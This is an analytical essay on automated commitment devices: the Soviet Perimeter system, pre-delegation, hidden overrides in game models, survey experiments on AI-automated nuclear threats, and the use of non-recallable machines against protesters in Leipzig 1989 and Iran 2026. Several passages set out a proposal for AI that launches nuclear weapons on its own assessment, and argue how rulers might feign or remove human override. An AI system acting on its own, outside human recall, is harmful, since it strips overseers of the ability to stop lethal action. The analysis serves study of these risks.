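Having a human crew in Perimeter might make some difference, judging from an episode in the 1970s, before the system existed. The Rocket Forces' command centre sent out a preliminary command by mistake. Only one missile division raised its readiness as the procedure required, while the others recognised the error. An automatic system would have followed the procedure everywhere. But those officers were working in peacetime, with nothing else to suggest a war. A bunker crew that had lost contact with Moscow and detected nuclear explosions would have less reason for doubt.

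Perimeter also reduces the number of people who could refuse to launch. In an ordinary launch, hundreds of officers at many sites must act. Blair says that once the command rockets are in the air, the system can bypass the commanders in the field completely, which leaves only the handful of people in the bunker able to refuse.

### Waiting instead of launching early

Thompson's Soviet sources told him that Perimeter was meant to restrain their own side. A leader who received an ambiguous warning could activate it and wait, knowing that if the warning was real and he died, retaliation would still follow.

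Suppose a leader thinks launching on a false alarm would be exactly as bad as failing to retaliate for a real attack. He receives a warning that is real with probability p. If a real attack would destroy any chance of retaliation, he does better to launch at once whenever p exceeds 0.5. Now suppose a backup system would still retaliate nine times in ten. Waiting is a mistake only if the attack is real and the backup fails, which has probability 0.1p, while launching is a mistake with probability 1 − p. He should now wait unless p exceeds 1/1.1, or about 0.91.

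Podvig's account partly fits this claim. He says that since the early 1970s the main Soviet plan had been to retaliate only after absorbing an attack, which required a command system that could survive one. If so, Perimeter supported a policy of waiting that Soviet planners had already adopted.

The argument also assumes that activation is harmless if the warning is false. Blair thought nobody could know the risk of an accidental launch, but that it clearly rose in a crisis, which is when leaders would activate the system. Podvig thinks the greater danger comes earlier, when officials assess the early-warning data and issue the preliminary command. Those steps already rely on automation, and a person who approves whatever the computer reports adds little protection.

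On 26 September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the signal to be an error and reported a false alarm. If Perimeter had been in service, and Petrov had believed the warning and his superiors had activated the system, it should have switched itself off when no explosions followed. A machine that responds to the warning itself, without waiting for explosions on the ground, lacks this protection against false alarms.

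In a 2019 article that Field describes, the American deterrence experts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that hypersonic and stealthy missiles left too little time for a human decision. They suggested that the United States might need a similar system, an artificial intelligence with responses fixed in advance. Unlike the Dead Hand, it would act on its own assessment of an incoming attack, without having to wait for a detonation.

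The political scientist Michael Horowitz gave Field several objections. People tend to trust automated systems too readily, so an officer in Petrov's position might not use his judgement, or there might be no such officer. Since no country has launched a nuclear missile attack on another, the designers would also have to train the system entirely on simulated data. And a country whose weapons can survive a first strike doesn't need to react so fast. Lowther and McGiffin reply that relying on a second strike means accepting that the first one will land.

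### Leaving the decision to other people

The United States dealt with the threat of decapitation mostly by giving authority to more people, which strategists call pre-delegation. Blair says that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s American commanders had authority to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. He presumed in 1993 that the arrangement remained in force, and wanted the president to revoke it.

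Pre-delegated authority to retaliate depends on nearly the same conditions as Perimeter, but a commander has to judge whether they are met. He can look for other explanations or decide that retaliation would serve no purpose. He can also make a mistake or exceed his authority, and the more commanders have that authority, the more likely one of them is to do so. Pre-delegation therefore makes it harder to prevent retaliation by killing the leaders, but it doesn't guarantee retaliation.

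Each new British prime minister writes by hand to the commanders of the country's four missile submarines, telling them what to do if a nuclear attack has destroyed the government. These "letters of last resort" stay in a safe on board, and officials destroy them unopened when the prime minister leaves office. The options are usually said to include retaliating, not retaliating, leaving the choice to the commander and placing the submarine under an ally's command.

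A prime minister's letter fixes the response in advance, as a program does, but a commander still has to open it and carry it out. The letter also need not order retaliation. Kahn had pointed out that a president whose anger had cooled would realise that nothing could undo the damage, and might find revenge less sensible than making the best of a bad situation. A prime minister writing in peacetime can reach the same conclusion and order restraint. Because the letters are secret, a potential attacker cannot rule out either order. Deterrence then rests on the chance of retaliation, as in Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance, and the prime minister doesn't have to commit Britain to retaliating.

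### Russian statements in 2025 and 2026

Russia has acknowledged Perimeter since at least 2011, when Sergei Karakaev, the commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, told a newspaper that it existed and was on combat duty. On 31 July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former president who is deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, invoked it in a threat. During a dispute over the war in Ukraine, he warned President Trump to remember how dangerous the "fabled 'Dead Hand'" could be, according to LADbible's *Russia has 'Doomsday' nuclear war response that will obliterate anything it targets*. Trump soon ordered nuclear submarines to deploy.

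An investigation by three news organisations revived interest in Perimeter in September 2026. One of its reports, Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026), used procurement records to show that Russia had greatly expanded a command bunker inside a mountain in the Urals between 2018 and 2024. The purchases included more than 600 kilometres of electric cable. Podvig accepts that there was a major upgrade but rejects the word "reactivated", because nobody had switched the system off. According to The Insider, a Russian colonel wrote in 2025 that the bunker had gone on combat duty in 2023 after years of trials.

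Yesina (2026), in *Russia Has Modernised the Perimeter Retaliatory Nuclear Strike System*, an article in the Russian government's newspaper, called the system automatic. Tyulyubaeva (2026), in *Expert Khodaryonok Explains the Purpose of Russia's Perimeter System*, quoted a colonel who works as a military commentator as saying that Perimeter would activate Russia's nuclear forces if an enemy had struck the country and nobody could reach its leaders. Neither of these state media articles makes clear whether an officer would still have to approve the launch, and both would have been useful to the Kremlin as warnings even if they were inaccurate.

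Medvedev regularly makes nuclear threats, not all of which rely on the Dead Hand. In November 2026 he wrote in a law journal that Ukraine and its allies had already created conditions in which Russia could consider a preventive nuclear strike. But he added that President Putin would "carefully weigh the consequences" first, as Cole (2026) reports in *What happened to Putin's six nuclear super weapons?* Such a threat leaves the decision with the ruler, so its targets can still hope he will decide against a strike.

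## Whether the people threatened believe the machine is out of the ruler's hands

A ruler can try to end that hope by announcing that the decision is no longer his. But the announcement is easy to make, and it would help him just as much if it were false. In the challenge game, the opposition stays at home because it knows that the ruler cannot stop the machine. A ruler who has given up recall but cannot convince anyone of it faces all the danger of the machine without deterring the opposition.

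### The hidden override

In this game, the ruler does best if he seems unable to stop the machine but secretly can. If the opposition believes he can't stop it and stays at home, he gets 10 either way. If the opposition challenges him anyway, he can stop the machine and concede, which gets him 4 instead of 1. The opposition can work this out too, so it has reason to doubt any ruler who says he has no override.

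*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes the same problem of belief with nuclear weapons. If automation helps a state coerce others, a state can gain by pretending to have automated while avoiding the risks of doing so. Leaders are also known to dislike giving up control over important decisions, which makes a state's claim to have automated harder to believe even when it is true.

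The opposition does not have to be certain that the override is gone, though. As with an unreliable machine, it will stay at home if it thinks the chance is more than one in four. It is harder to explain why the opposition should put the chance even that high if an honest ruler and a bluffing one would make the same announcement.

It is harder for a ruler to prove that a machine cannot be recalled than for a driver in a game of chicken to throw away the steering wheel in view of the other driver. Protesters cannot watch a programmer delete the stop command, and from the street, a machine that would obey the command looks the same as one that would not. Even if the command has been deleted, the next software update might restore it.

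### When the target's view is slightly unreliable

Arguments for commitment usually assume that one side moves first and that the other sees the move perfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, separated the two assumptions and found that even slight noise in what the second side sees eliminates the advantage of moving first.

A small change to the challenge game shows why. Suppose an override is also useful when the opposition does not challenge the ruler, because it lets him stop the machine if it fires by mistake. If this is worth 1 to him, the payoffs to him and the opposition, in that order, are as follows.

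| Ruler's choice | Opposition stays at home | Opposition challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the override | 10, 0 | 4, 5 |
| Removes the override | 9, 0 | 1, −15 |

If the opposition could see the ruler's choice perfectly, he would remove the override and get 9, since keeping it would bring a challenge and leave him with 4. The result changes if the opposition relies on a source in the ministry who is right nine times in ten. If the opposition is certain that the ruler has removed the override, it will treat any report to the contrary as the source's mistake and won't challenge him. The ruler can then safely keep the override and get 10, so the opposition would be wrong to be certain. The only stable outcome in which neither side randomizes is that the ruler keeps the override, the opposition expects this and challenges him, and he gets 4, which is no better than he would do without the source.

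That result assumes that neither side randomises. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, showed that Bagwell's game always has another solution, in which the players do randomise, and that its outcome is close to that of full commitment when the noise is small. In the example, the ruler removes the override three times in four. The opposition stays at home whenever its source reports that the override is gone, and challenges about 22 per cent of the time when the source reports that it is still there. Neither side can do better by changing its behaviour, and the ruler averages about 8.8, almost as much as with a perfectly visible commitment. The opposition has a reason to listen to its source because it doesn't already know what the ruler has done.

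The signal still has to be fairly accurate. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, computed the solutions to Bagwell's example and found that one with a high probability of commitment exists if the signal is right at least three times in four. But even at 99 per cent accuracy there were two others, one with no commitment and one with a very low probability of it. The opposition could therefore have good evidence from the ruler and still expect him to cheat.

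People seem to be less suspicious than the theory predicts. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (2000) tested four versions of a game like Bagwell's in the laboratory, each with a different signal quality. It found no support among experienced players for the claim that the first mover's advantage vanishes. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that a small cost of observing the first mover's choice can destroy the value of commitment, just as noise can, but that the value returns if the players are not perfectly rational.

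Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, explain why such results are unlikely to hold outside a model. The results require a target who is certain what the other side has done and therefore learns nothing by looking. A real opposition probably has some doubts about the ruler's preferences, or even his sanity, so it has a reason to look and to take what it sees seriously.

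They also analyse a case in which the second side sees either the truth or nothing. In their example of two competing firms, the first commits itself if its rival has at least a three in four chance of seeing the commitment. For the ruler in the table, a much lower probability is enough. If the opposition trusts him but has a probability p of finding conclusive proof of an override, keeping one is worth 10 − 6p to him on average, which is less than the 9 he gets from honesty once p exceeds one in six. A modest risk that conclusive proof will leak might therefore keep a ruler honest, whereas the opposition can always dismiss a fairly reliable rumour as a mistake.

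### Secret instructions to an agent

An enforcer acts on a ruler's behalf, so its program resembles a contract between an employer and an agent. A tenant might give in sooner after seeing that the landlord's lawyer would lose the whole fee by settling. Katz (1991) found in *Game-Playing Agents* that if outsiders cannot see the contract, hiring the agent does not change the game's Nash equilibria, the outcomes in which neither side can gain by changing only its own behaviour. An employer could always claim to have signed a tough contract and secretly sign a convenient one.

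Katz's negative answer depends on two conditions. Everyone must know that some contract would solve the ordinary problems of employing an agent, such as getting the agent to work hard, and the employer and the agent must have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz expects these conditions to fail in most real cases. Terms meant only to motivate the agent or to share risk may then commit the agent as a side effect. For example, a ministry that cannot watch its police commanders might pay them for each arrest. Protesters who know that such bonuses are common could expect the police to be harsher than the ministry would like, even without having seen a commander's contract.

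A machine needs no bonus and has no concern about income, so the ruler can give it exactly the program he privately prefers. This comes close to the case in which secret instructions commit nobody. If nobody has seen the program, a police chief known to be harsh might be a more convincing commitment than the machine.

Engineering needs can sometimes replace the bonus. The drones that hit Zaporizhzhia had no antenna, most likely because the enemy would have jammed a radio link. An opponent who knows about the jamming has reason to believe the link is missing without trusting the sender's word. A ruler whose police machines work in a city where nobody jams their signals would have no such reason to leave out the radio.

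People can also infer something from seeing someone delegate. *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) describes a game in which one player can offer another either $1 or $5 out of $6. If the second player refuses, both get nothing, so she would accept $1, and that is all she is offered. But suppose she can hire an agent under a secret contract that rewards either accepting any offer or holding out for $5. The first player sees the agent and may reason that she wouldn't pay somebody to accept $1 when she could do so herself. If he concludes that the agent will hold out, he offers $5.

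This works only if hiring the agent costs less than the $4 she gains, and if she cannot secretly change the contract afterwards. In another equilibrium, she hires nobody because the first player would assume any agent was soft. Koçkesen and Ok think that assumption is unreasonable, because hiring an agent takes too much time and effort to be a mistake.

When a ruler replaces police with machines, the opposition can infer less about whether he has given up control. He might want machines because they are cheaper or because they do not refuse orders, and both reasons apply equally to machines he can recall. A hidden override is also much like a secret change to a delegate's contract, which Koçkesen and Ok have to rule out.

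### Perimeter and secrecy

In the 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has built a doomsday machine but not yet told anyone, and the title character points out that secrecy defeats its purpose. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation used his line as the title of its 2009 article on Perimeter. The Soviet system entered service in January 1985, but experts did not publish articles about it until the early 1990s, according to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* When Thompson told James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, about the system, Woolsey replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that." Woolsey may have been discreet, but his answer suggests he was not convinced that Perimeter existed, so it may not have worked as a threat to Washington.

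The secrecy makes more sense if frightening Washington was not the main aim. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) includes a December 1992 interview with Varfolomei Korobushin, a retired general and former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces. Asked about deterrence, he said the leadership might have thought in those terms, but the military planned its forces around launching them while enemy missiles were still in the air. Thompson's sources described Perimeter as a backup that gave Soviet leaders the confidence to wait, and it would have done that just as well if no foreigner had heard of it.

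Korobushin also said that nobody would have to push a button. Yarynich, the retired colonel behind most Western accounts, said that officers in a bunker made the final decision. Both men had worked on Soviet nuclear command, and they were speaking after the Cold War, when neither had much reason to bluff. They still disagreed about whether a person had to make the final decision, which is what an enemy would most need to know. The interview record comes from notes, so some of the disagreement may be a matter of wording. An American president in 1985 would have had far less information than these interviews provide.

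Korobushin added that the system was off and would come on only in a crisis. A target therefore has to know whether the machine exists, whether somebody has switched it on, and whether anybody can switch it off again.

### What a ruler can show, and what remains in doubt

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a government could begin with a demonstration. A successful test can show that the machine works, provided the audience understands what it is watching, as American intelligence at first did not in Perimeter's 1984 test. But it does little to show that the ruler cannot override the machine. Even if witnesses see him order it to stop and it carries on, he might have deliberately sent the wrong code.

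He could also stake his reputation on a public statement. Schwartz and Horowitz cite research which found that audience costs exist to some extent even in autocracies, and that private messages to an opponent can also help. But a ruler who lies about an override suffers only if the lie comes out. In the original challenge game, using a secret override leaves him 3 better off. If exposure would lose him authority worth 5, he would still use the override unless the chance of exposure were above 60 per cent. He could make exposure less likely by blaming a technical fault.

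Reputation may matter more over several crises. Schwartz and Horowitz expect a government to have more trouble convincing others of its later claims if it has been caught bluffing, and less if it has told the truth. But a ruler who plans to make only one such threat has little to gain from a record of honesty.

Intelligence from spies or intercepted messages can be more convincing than a ruler's statement because he did not volunteer it, though he may have planted it. Spies are also better at finding a stop command than at proving that none exists. A captured manual that describes one shows that the machine can be stopped, but a manual that doesn't mention one may be incomplete.

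Governments have reasons to keep the program secret, even though inspecting it seems the most direct test of whether a ruler can recall the machine. Schwartz and Horowitz think states are highly unlikely to share their source code, since an enemy might find a weakness in it. A ruler would have a similar worry at home, because protesters could learn from the code what size of crowd the machine ignores. Even if he published it, readers would not learn whether the machines in the street run that program, or whether a technician can cut their power. A machine built without a radio receiver would be closer to the discarded steering wheel, but outsiders would need to take one apart to be sure it had no receiver, and the ruler would have to let them choose which one.

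A target can also judge whether the ruler had a motive to give up control. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a claim to have done so is easier to believe from a government that is losing a war and has to gamble, or from an autocrat known to distrust the army. Distrust of the army is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because a ruler who distrusts his officers could prevent them from stopping the machine and still keep a switch for himself.

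A government might choose to say nothing definite. Schwartz and Horowitz note that ambiguity would leave some doubt in an opponent's mind, with less damage to the government's reputation and less risk of escalation. In the challenge game, a vague hint is enough only if the opposition then believes the chance of repression is above one in four.

### The panopticon bluff

A ruler can benefit from what people believe about machines without building very capable ones. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a round prison in which one guard could be watching any inmate at any moment. If citizens think AI surveillance covers everything they do, they censor themselves even where nobody is watching, so the state gets more obedience than its cameras and computers alone could produce.

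Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that this obedience is fragile, because people who only pretend to be loyal mislead their rulers about public opinion. When a system visibly fails, fear can quickly turn into anger. They support this with research on "algorithm aversion", which suggests that people become less willing to defer to an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. That research may not fully apply to armed machines, because people can ignore a forecast they distrust, while an unreliable gun may frighten them more than a reliable one.

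During the pandemic, Chinese citizens had a health code on their phones that turned green, yellow or red and determined whether they could travel. In 2022, customers of several rural banks in Henan province wanted to protest after losing access to their savings, and local officials reportedly turned their codes red to keep them from travelling. This made enforcement harsher, but it also revealed that somebody could change the system's decisions by hand. A ruler who claims that nobody controls his machines must avoid such interventions, even when they would help him in the short run.

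Iran's government put up AI cameras to catch women who broke the dress code, but the cameras' reach was too limited, and many women went on breaking it. Protests still broke out in all 31 provinces in January 2026. People who had judged that the cameras could not stop them were right, but the government was still willing to have them shot. It survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded thirty thousand.

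How quickly people stop believing a ruler's bluff depends on how much they learn when the machine fails to attack once. Suppose the opposition thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the ruler has no override, and that a machine without one would attack nine times in ten. The chance of repression is then 0.36, which is enough to keep people at home. A small group protests anyway, and nothing happens. A ruler with a hidden override would have stopped the machine, but a machine without one would have held back only one time in ten. The probability that there is no override therefore falls to 0.04/(0.04 + 0.6), or about 6 per cent, and the next protest goes ahead, so a ruler may be able to use a hidden override only once before everyone knows about it.

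### The British experiments

Three experiments in Britain, which Schwartz and Horowitz published in January 2026, provide the most direct evidence on whether automation makes a threat more believable. Respondents read about a crisis in 2030 in which Russia has invaded Estonia. President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version Putin would make the final decision, while in the other he has announced that Russia's artificial intelligence will launch automatically if its early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft.

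The first study, in September 2023, involved 800 British citizens, about 400 for each version. On average, those who read about the automated threat put the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed the line 12.3 percentage points higher than the other group did. They were also less willing for NATO to cross it, with 20 per cent strongly opposed, compared with 10.9 per cent of the other group. Even so, between 42 and 47 per cent supported defying Putin, perhaps because Estonia is an ally or because they thought he was bluffing.

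Automation also raised the perceived risk that Russia would launch by accident, when NATO had not crossed the line, by more than 13 points. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that this fear might encourage a target to back down. But it gives the target a reason to back down only if doing so makes an accident less likely, for instance by ending the crisis so that Russia switches the system off.

*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025), an earlier version of the work, provides a baseline for judging the size of these effects. All respondents in the first study began with a vaguer warning from Putin that did not mention nuclear weapons. After that warning, 35 per cent thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line. After an explicit nuclear threat of either kind, 56 per cent did, and support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 per cent. A ruler can evidently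 change many people's minds with an explicit threat, without automating anything.

The second study, in February 2024, had about 1,060 respondents and milder wording. Respondents in the first study had read that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The second study omitted that sentence because a real system might well include an override, and it also omitted the matching sentence about Putin from the other version. Automation still made the threat more credible. The effect on willingness to back down was in the same direction as before but was no longer statistically significant.

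This comparison is the closest to a test of whether an override matters, but it is only suggestive. The two studies used different people at different times, and a significant result in one and an insignificant result in the other do not prove that the wording made the difference.

For the third study, in October 2024, YouGov surveyed 117 members of the British parliament. Each read both versions, in random order and with the milder wording. Their support for defying Putin was about nine points lower when the threat was automated. But they put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent in both cases, and they did not rate an accident as significantly more likely with automation.

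Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations for why the MPs were more willing to yield to the automated threat even though they did not find it more believable. The MPs may have been less sure how believable it was, since nobody can bargain with an automated system, and preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought they could justify backing down to voters more easily by pointing to an unprecedented machine. The study did not test either explanation. Even among the public, perceived credibility accounted for only a little over a quarter of automation's effect on willingness to back down, according to the 2025 version. Automation may therefore put pressure on people in ways that have little to do with a ruler giving up control.

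All three studies also skipped what would be the hardest step for a real ruler, convincing people that the system is automated. In the automated version, respondents read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed Putin's order and that the system was on. Schwartz and Horowitz did this deliberately, to compare two threats in their strong forms, and they leave the role of uncertainty to later research. Doubt would probably shrink the effects. If respondents had given the claim of automation a 50% chance of being true and simply averaged the two cases, the 12.3-point effect in the first study would have been about 6 points.

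### From nuclear threats to police force

Schwartz and Horowitz say their findings may be relevant to threats with conventional weapons, but they did not test any. The force police use at home differs in ways that affect whether people believe a threat.

A nuclear attack on a nuclear power could be suicidal, so a threat to launch one is not very credible, and automation can make it much more so. Most people already believe that a government might order its police to shoot, so automation adds less credibility to that threat unless the ruler is known to be reluctant.

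Protesters also lack the intelligence agencies that settled the question for the British respondents. They have to rely on leaks, rumours and the ruler's own media. Even if a few organisers had proof that the override was gone, a ruler who had told the truth would still need them to convince the crowd. The organisers might prefer to keep quiet, since the news would keep their supporters at home.

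People can learn from experience with police machines, which they cannot do with nuclear ones. They can see whether the machines act in smaller incidents and spare anyone the ruler would want to protect. An attack on a protest does not show that the ruler can no longer override the machines, because he may have been content to let it happen. An attack on his own supporters would be much better evidence, since he would almost certainly have stopped it if he could.

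## Automatic threats against a population

A population may be harder to deter than a foreign government, even if people believe that their ruler cannot recall the machines. A government can weigh a threat and order everyone under it to comply, but the people in a population decide separately, often with little idea of what the others will do. Protesters facing human forces can also hope that the soldiers will refuse to fire or that the ruler will give in.

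### Soldiers who refuse and rulers who give in

Suppose protesters think there is a probability r that the ruler will order his forces to fire, and a probability s that the forces will obey. The chance of repression is then r × s, and in the challenge game it has to exceed 0.25 to keep people at home. If r is 0.4 and s is 0.5, the chance is 0.2 and the protest goes ahead. Machines that obey every order raise s to 1 and the chance of repression to 0.4, which is enough to prevent the protest.

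If people think the ruler is squeamish and put r, the chance that he would order repression, at only 0.2, obedient machines cannot raise the chance of repression above that. He can then deter the protest only with a machine that fires without an order and that he cannot stop. With such a machine, the chance of repression no longer depends on r.

Protesters in Leipzig, East Germany, benefited from both weaknesses in the autumn of 1989. On 2 October up to 20,000 people marched, and police with helmets, shields, batons and dogs used more force than the city's protesters had yet faced, according to *October 2, 1989*, a page by the Runde Ecke museum in Leipzig. The regime openly threatened to use firearms at the next march, a week later. *9 October in Leipzig* describes rumours of waiting tanks and an order to shoot. At least 70,000 people marched anyway, and the 8,000 police and soldiers sent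 to stop them withdrew.

It is not clear how close the forces in Leipzig came to shooting. Schneider's *The Triumph of Nonviolence in Leipzig*, an eyewitness account, reports that local leaders chose restraint and that it remains uncertain whether there was a special order to shoot. The city's police chief suggested a retreat while Erich Honecker, East Germany's leader, was unavailable, according to Runde Ecke Leipzig's *October 9, 1989*. No order to intervene had come from Berlin. Kathrin Mahler Walther, then an 18-year-old activist, recalled in DW's *The peaceful protest that brought down East Germany* that when people realised the forces would not fire, it meant that "from now on, there will be dialogue".

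The evidence of disobedience is clearer for the day before. Honecker and his minister for state security, Erich Mielke, ordered mass arrests, but local offices of the Stasi, the secret police, ignored the order (Dragu and Gieczewski, *Strength in Numbers?*, 2024).

On 9 October 1989, 70,000 people marched in Leipzig in protest against the East German government. Obedient machines would have attacked them if Berlin had ordered it, but no such order came, so the machines might have done nothing. If they had answered to the police chief, he could have withdrawn them as he withdrew his men. A machine that was set to attack any large march and could not be recalled would have fired on the protesters whatever anyone in Leipzig or Berlin wanted.

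Security forces may do less than a ruler pays for even when they do not openly refuse orders. In Dragu and Gieczewski's model, a security chief receives a budget B, spends part of it on protecting the ruler and pockets the rest. If the ruler falls, the chief loses a share γ of the pocketed money. A fully competent chief spends B/2 − (1 − γ)/(2γ) on protection, or nothing if that is negative. A chief who would lose all the pocketed money still keeps half the budget. Because the ruler's wealth is at most 1, B/2 − 1/2 cannot be positive, so a chief who would lose only half spends nothing on protection.

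The officials who buy and maintain the machines can still pocket money. Dragu and Gieczewski's other example is the Russian army that invaded Ukraine in 2022, which had better equipment than its opponent but performed badly because of corruption.

### Iran in January 2026

In Iran, human forces killed thousands of protesters within two days in January 2026, according to Alhurra's *After Six Months* (2026). A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that such killings "occurred on a massive scale in all provinces", according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). The mission judged the crackdown a crime against humanity, The National's *Iran protest crackdown amounted to crimes against humanity, UN mission says* (2026) reports.

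In effect, r and s were both close to 1, so a machine could have added little to the chance of repression, though it might have changed who did the killing. A ruler may bring in foreign militias because he doubts that his own soldiers will fire on their neighbours, and obedient machines would remove that worry. Iran's government brought in foreign militias, though possibly for a different reason.

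Whether a non-recallable machine would have prevented the protests depends on what the protesters expected. The crackdown on the 2022 protests had left hundreds dead, according to AFP's *Amnesty says Iran committed 'crimes against humanity' in crackdown on 2022 protests* (2026). If people expected something similar and met something far worse, a machine known to attack every crowd might have kept many of them at home. If they expected a massacre and came anyway because they found life under the regime intolerable, the machine would have deterred few of them. The death toll is consistent with either explanation.

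By 2026 few Iranians can have expected their ruler to hesitate to order mass killing, so Iran gives little support to the idea that a ruler needs a machine to make such a threat credible.

### Deterring a crowd

A person deciding whether to join a protest has to guess how many others will come, because a larger crowd usually means a smaller risk for each member. Suppose the machines can hit 200 people before they run out of ammunition, marching is worth 1 to each person, and being hit costs 100. In a crowd of n people, each has a 200/n chance of being hit, so marching is worthwhile if

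100 × 200/n < 1,

which means that n must be above 20,000. Someone who expects a crowd of 10,000 stays at home, and someone who expects 70,000 goes. If everyone shares either expectation, it comes true. The same machine may therefore face an empty square one week and a full one the next, although nobody has changed their mind about whether it will fire.

The ruler could buy more ammunition. If the machines could hit 2,000 people, the crowd would have to exceed 200,000. But even very heavy killing can leave each person with fairly good odds of surviving. If three million Iranians took part in the January protests and thirty thousand died, a protester had a one in a hundred chance of being killed.

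Alternatively, the machine could attack before the crowd has grown. That requires a low threshold, perhaps a few dozen people, which a funeral or a queue outside a bank could also reach. The Leipzig marches began after prayers for peace in the city's churches. A machine that attacked the crowd gathered for the prayers would have punished people who had not yet broken any rule against marching.

The ruler also has to specify which acts the machine will punish, and protesters will look for acts that the rule doesn't cover. In November 2022, people protesting against China's pandemic restrictions held up blank sheets of paper. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this a clever way to express dissent without writing anything forbidden, and say that it made the protests harder to suppress. A machine that reacted only to banned slogans would have missed these protesters. A rule against holding up paper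 would have been easy to enforce but would also have covered many people who were not protesting.

If the trigger is violence by protesters, any one person in the crowd can set it off, including a government agent who wants a massacre. Activists in Leipzig handed out 30,000 leaflets asking both the marchers and the security forces to avoid violence. Police officers who have read such a leaflet may overlook a single thrown stone, but a machine that treats one stone as the trigger will fire on everybody.

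For the threat to work, people who obey also have to be safe. Anastasopoulos and Lian warn that systems which mistakenly flag innocent people teach citizens that compliance is "no guarantee of safety". In the challenge game, if the machine attacks a protest with probability 0.3, protesting is worth 5 − 20 × 0.3 = −1. Staying at home is normally worth 0, but if people who stay at home have a probability a of suffering the same payoff of −15, staying at home is worth −15a. Once a exceeds 1/15, they would do better to protest. Making the machine quicker to fire can therefore weaken the ruler's threat, if the extra victims are mostly people who were obeying him.

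Going home after a protest is compliance too, and it is often dangerous. Alhurra reported that six months after the killings in Iran, dozens of prisoners connected with the protests were under sentence of death. The Chinese government lifted most of its pandemic restrictions in December 2022, but the authorities also detained or pressured some of the protesters. A ruler could program a machine to spare anyone who leaves the square, but his police could still arrest them the following week. People who expect to be arrested anyway have less reason to leave.

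### When repression deters protest and when it enlarges it

Repression can enlarge a protest movement by giving people a new grievance. In Leipzig, the crowd more than tripled in the week after the police used batons and dogs. In Iran, the 2022 crackdown and the street cameras that followed did not prevent the protests of January 2026, which Anastasopoulos and Lian call the largest since 1979. In both places people had other reasons to be angry, so the repression may not have caused the larger protests. Mass emigration from East Germany, for instance, led more of those who remained to protest openly.

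Yet the killings of January 2026 kept Iran's government in power. These cases may mean that beatings and arrests can anger more people than they frighten, while a massacre can clear the streets, at least for a time. But a few famous cases are weak evidence, and they probably exaggerate the backlash, because protests that grew after a crackdown are much better recorded than protests that people were too afraid to start.

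Hesitation may also matter. The Leipzig police used force on 2 October and held back on 9 October, so people learned that the regime was brutal and then that it would stop short of shooting. If the regime had used a machine it could not recall, people would still have had the grievance but would not have seen the regime hold back. A ruler who wanted to calm them through restraint would have been unable to.

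### Whether hidden discontent makes a dictator less secure

Fear can also keep a ruler from learning that he is unpopular. Ronald Wintrobe argued in 1998 that frightened subjects hide their discontent, so a more powerful dictator has more reason to be afraid. In December 1989 Nicolae Ceauşescu, Romania's communist leader, addressed a crowd that party officials had assembled in Bucharest, while unrest was spreading in Timişoara. A film of the speech shows his shock when people jeered, four days before he was executed.

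*Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2026, American Journal of Political Science) uses a formal model to examine Wintrobe's argument. The full model is in a working paper (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024). In the model, repression makes public displays of support less trustworthy and makes it easier for the ruler to mobilise his security forces. A ruler who mobilises them always survives. Otherwise, he falls if the opposition challenges him and he turns out to be unpopular.

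Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that the ruler is popular, and that the opposition loses the equivalent of half the value of holding power if it challenges him. A popular ruler always gets cheers. Under a mild regime, an unpopular one gets them half the time, so a ruler who is cheered is popular with probability 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5), or about 57 per cent. That is high enough for the opposition to leave him alone. If people jeer, he knows he has to mobilise, so he survives either way.

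Under a harsher regime, an unpopular ruler gets cheers eight times in ten, so a ruler who is cheered has only a 45 per cent chance of being popular. The opposition will now challenge him unless he mobilises. If mobilising would take away 70 per cent of the value he gets from power, he does better to gamble that the cheers are sincere. He then falls whenever he is unpopular and people cheer anyway, which has probability 0.6 × 0.8, or 48 per cent.

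Under a very harsh regime, cheers mean almost nothing, but mobilising might reduce the value of power to the ruler by only 20 per cent. He mobilises every time and survives. So in the model, Wintrobe is right about rulers who repress enough to hide discontent but not enough to make the loss from mobilising small.

Such a ruler can improve his position with elections that are partly free. In the harsher regime of the example, he could rig the vote so that he always wins if he is popular and wins five times in six if he is not. A victory would still convince the opposition to stay at home. After a display of public support, his chance of losing power would fall from about 55 per cent to 9 per cent. The 2026 article concludes that managing information in this way can let a ruler be more repressive. The working paper found that it could lead to more or less repression, depending on how easily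 he could build the apparatus.

A ruler whose enforcer cannot be recalled has in effect mobilised permanently, so he no longer has to guess whether his subjects' public support is sincere. He also avoids what Gehlbach and colleagues describe as the "punisher's dilemma", in which the more threatened a ruler is, the more he must pay his agents, perhaps until his threat of repression is no longer credible.

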